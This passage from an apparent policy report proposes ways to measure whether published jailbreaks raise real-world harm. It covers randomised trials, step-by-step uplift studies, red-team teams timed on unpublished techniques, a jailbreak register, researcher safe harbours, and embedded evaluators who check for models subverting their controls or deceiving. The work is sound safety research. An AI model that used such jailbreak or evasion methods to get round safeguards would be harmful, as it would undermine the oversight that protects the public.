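A trial with four groups would need about 1,700 people, or about 2,300 if the researchers tighten the significance level to allow for three comparisons. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took up to 156 hours per person. At that rate, 1,700 people would spend up to about 265,000 hours, so a trial this size is realistic only for tasks done at a computer. Easier tasks with larger effects need far fewer people, about 90 per group to detect a rise from 30% to 50%.

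If 5% of each group completed the task, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 points. That would rule out a 5-point rise but not a 2-point one. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 3,650 people per group.

Participants can also spoil the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. If 30% of the safeguarded group secretly gets the full benefit of the jailbreak, that group's completion rate rises to 6.5%, and detecting the remaining difference takes about 970 people per group instead of 430.

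Romero-Severson and colleagues approach sample size differently. They want to learn how AI helps people and where it fails them, and they suggest that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. If that chance is 5%, the group needs about 20 people. Watching them closely could reveal why an attack stalls, for example because the model can't detect that someone is misusing a piece of equipment. But 20 people are too few to establish whether the completion rate has risen from 5% to 10%.

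New models may also replace the tested ones before the results appear, as happened to the RAND hacking trial. Researchers could keep a trial open, add a group for each new model and publish results every few months. They should compare each model's group only with people recruited over the same period, since the search engine and the free models improve too.

### Measuring the steps towards a rare catastrophe

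No trial can measure mass-casualty attacks directly, because nobody could let participants attempt them. The trial would also have to be enormous. If an attacker had a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing an attack and a jailbreak doubled that chance, detecting the difference would take about 2.4 million people per group.

Researchers can instead measure the steps that such an attack requires. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of success for someone who has completed the previous ones. The whole attack then has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If the jailbreak doubles the chance at one step, from 10% to 20%, it also doubles the chance of the whole attack, and detecting the rise at that step takes only about 200 people per group. Participants can work with a harmless virus or an isolated computer network, and the researchers can keep the exact tasks confidential. Romero-Severson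 and colleagues say someone must watch the participants directly throughout, partly for safety.

Researchers would have to give every participant the finished product of the previous step, or hardly anyone would reach the fifth step. But the few real attackers who got that far would be more skilled than the average participant, and might gain either more or less from the jailbreak. Errors in the five estimates also multiply, as they do in the chain from publication to harm. A laboratory study also leaves out some steps, such as buying materials without attracting attention.

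If such studies found that a jailbreak made no measurable difference at any step, people who expect mass harm from it should lower their estimates. People who call it harmless should raise theirs if it clearly helped at the step where most attempts fail. The probability of mass harm would still be uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and people would still disagree about how to treat a risk they can't estimate precisely.

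### Test teams and a register

Publication might also matter by saving attackers the work of finding a technique. To measure that saving, researchers would recruit teams and randomly give some of them a technique that isn't public yet. All the teams would then attack the same deployed model, and the researchers would record how long each takes to get an answer that experts confirm is usable. The study has to be done before publication, because afterward nobody can be sure that the other teams don't have the technique.

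Timing the teams requires fewer participants than counting completed attacks. To detect a doubling of the rate at which teams succeed, with the same power and significance level, researchers need about

4 × 7.85 ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 65 successes

across both groups. If 80% of teams succeed within the time limit, that is about 40 teams in each. Novices and experts need separate tests.

A third group of teams could receive only a general description of the technique. If they succeed almost as fast as teams given the exact prompt, withholding the prompt protects very little. If they do no better than teams given nothing, researchers can publish descriptions with less worry.

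The remaining study in the table would keep a register of every published jailbreak, grouped by type and added on the day it appears. For each one, testers would record how long the jailbreak works and how many copies circulate, and developers would report whether they found serious misuse in their logs.

A register of 450 techniques would be large enough to distinguish the two predictions. If developers found no serious misuse of any of them within a year, the true share seriously misused would be below about 1 in 150 by the rule of three, well under the 1 in 20 the worried side predicted. If they found 23 cases, the share would be about 1 in 20 and the other side would be wrong. The register would also need the same planted cases as the log audit, to check that developers can recognise misuse.

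The Frontier Model Forum might be able to host such a register. Its mandate covers sharing information between industry, civil society and government, but its current agreement covers only member firms. An open register would give attackers a convenient catalogue, so the public version should leave out working prompts.

### Permission to test

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that company policies don't allow independent researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who do so risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

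*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies commit not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow established disclosure practices, or close their accounts. It also says a company should not be the sole judge of who is acting in good faith.

The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne (2026) announced a framework in January to fill that gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if others sue them, but adoption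 is voluntary.

Some company rules still conflict with the studies described above. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, allows only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. One or two answers may prove that a jailbreak works, but measuring its success rate takes hundreds of requests.

### Access to company data

Log audits need data that only the companies hold. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks. This requirement applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and lawmakers wrote it with social networks and search engines in mind. A similar rule for chatbot logs would let researchers request an audit without depending on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's draft bill is a partial step towards such a rule,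 since evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer, but it is an early private draft and one of several competing proposals.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

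METR still has no access to customer data, so its staff could not read the conversations that a log audit depends on. This restriction is justified on privacy grounds, because most of those conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. As a compromise, METR could specify the search, and Anthropic's staff could run it and hand over only the counts. METR could then use planted accounts to check that the search worked.

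SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the evaluator whose subject is closest to jailbreak misuse, but it has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Reuters reports that evaluators with its level of access need approval to publish. Reuters also reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators.

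OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators in November. They will mainly study how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company monitors them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their own training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR's two assessments will cover alignment and monitoring, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these plans includes counting how many users try a published jailbreak.

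Critics say that OpenAI's programme also falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo did secure the right to publicly disclose the limits it worked under, which at least lets readers judge how far to trust a finding of no problems.

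Evaluators working inside a developer could still settle some disputes about jailbreaks without seeing customer data. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify each of the developer's stated safety claims. Apollo's concern is models that subvert their developers, but the approach would also suit Anthropic's claims about Fable 5. With access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Amazon's report, METR could measure how often the new classifier stops the technique and test whether the jailbroken model finds flaws that only Mythos 5 should be able to find.
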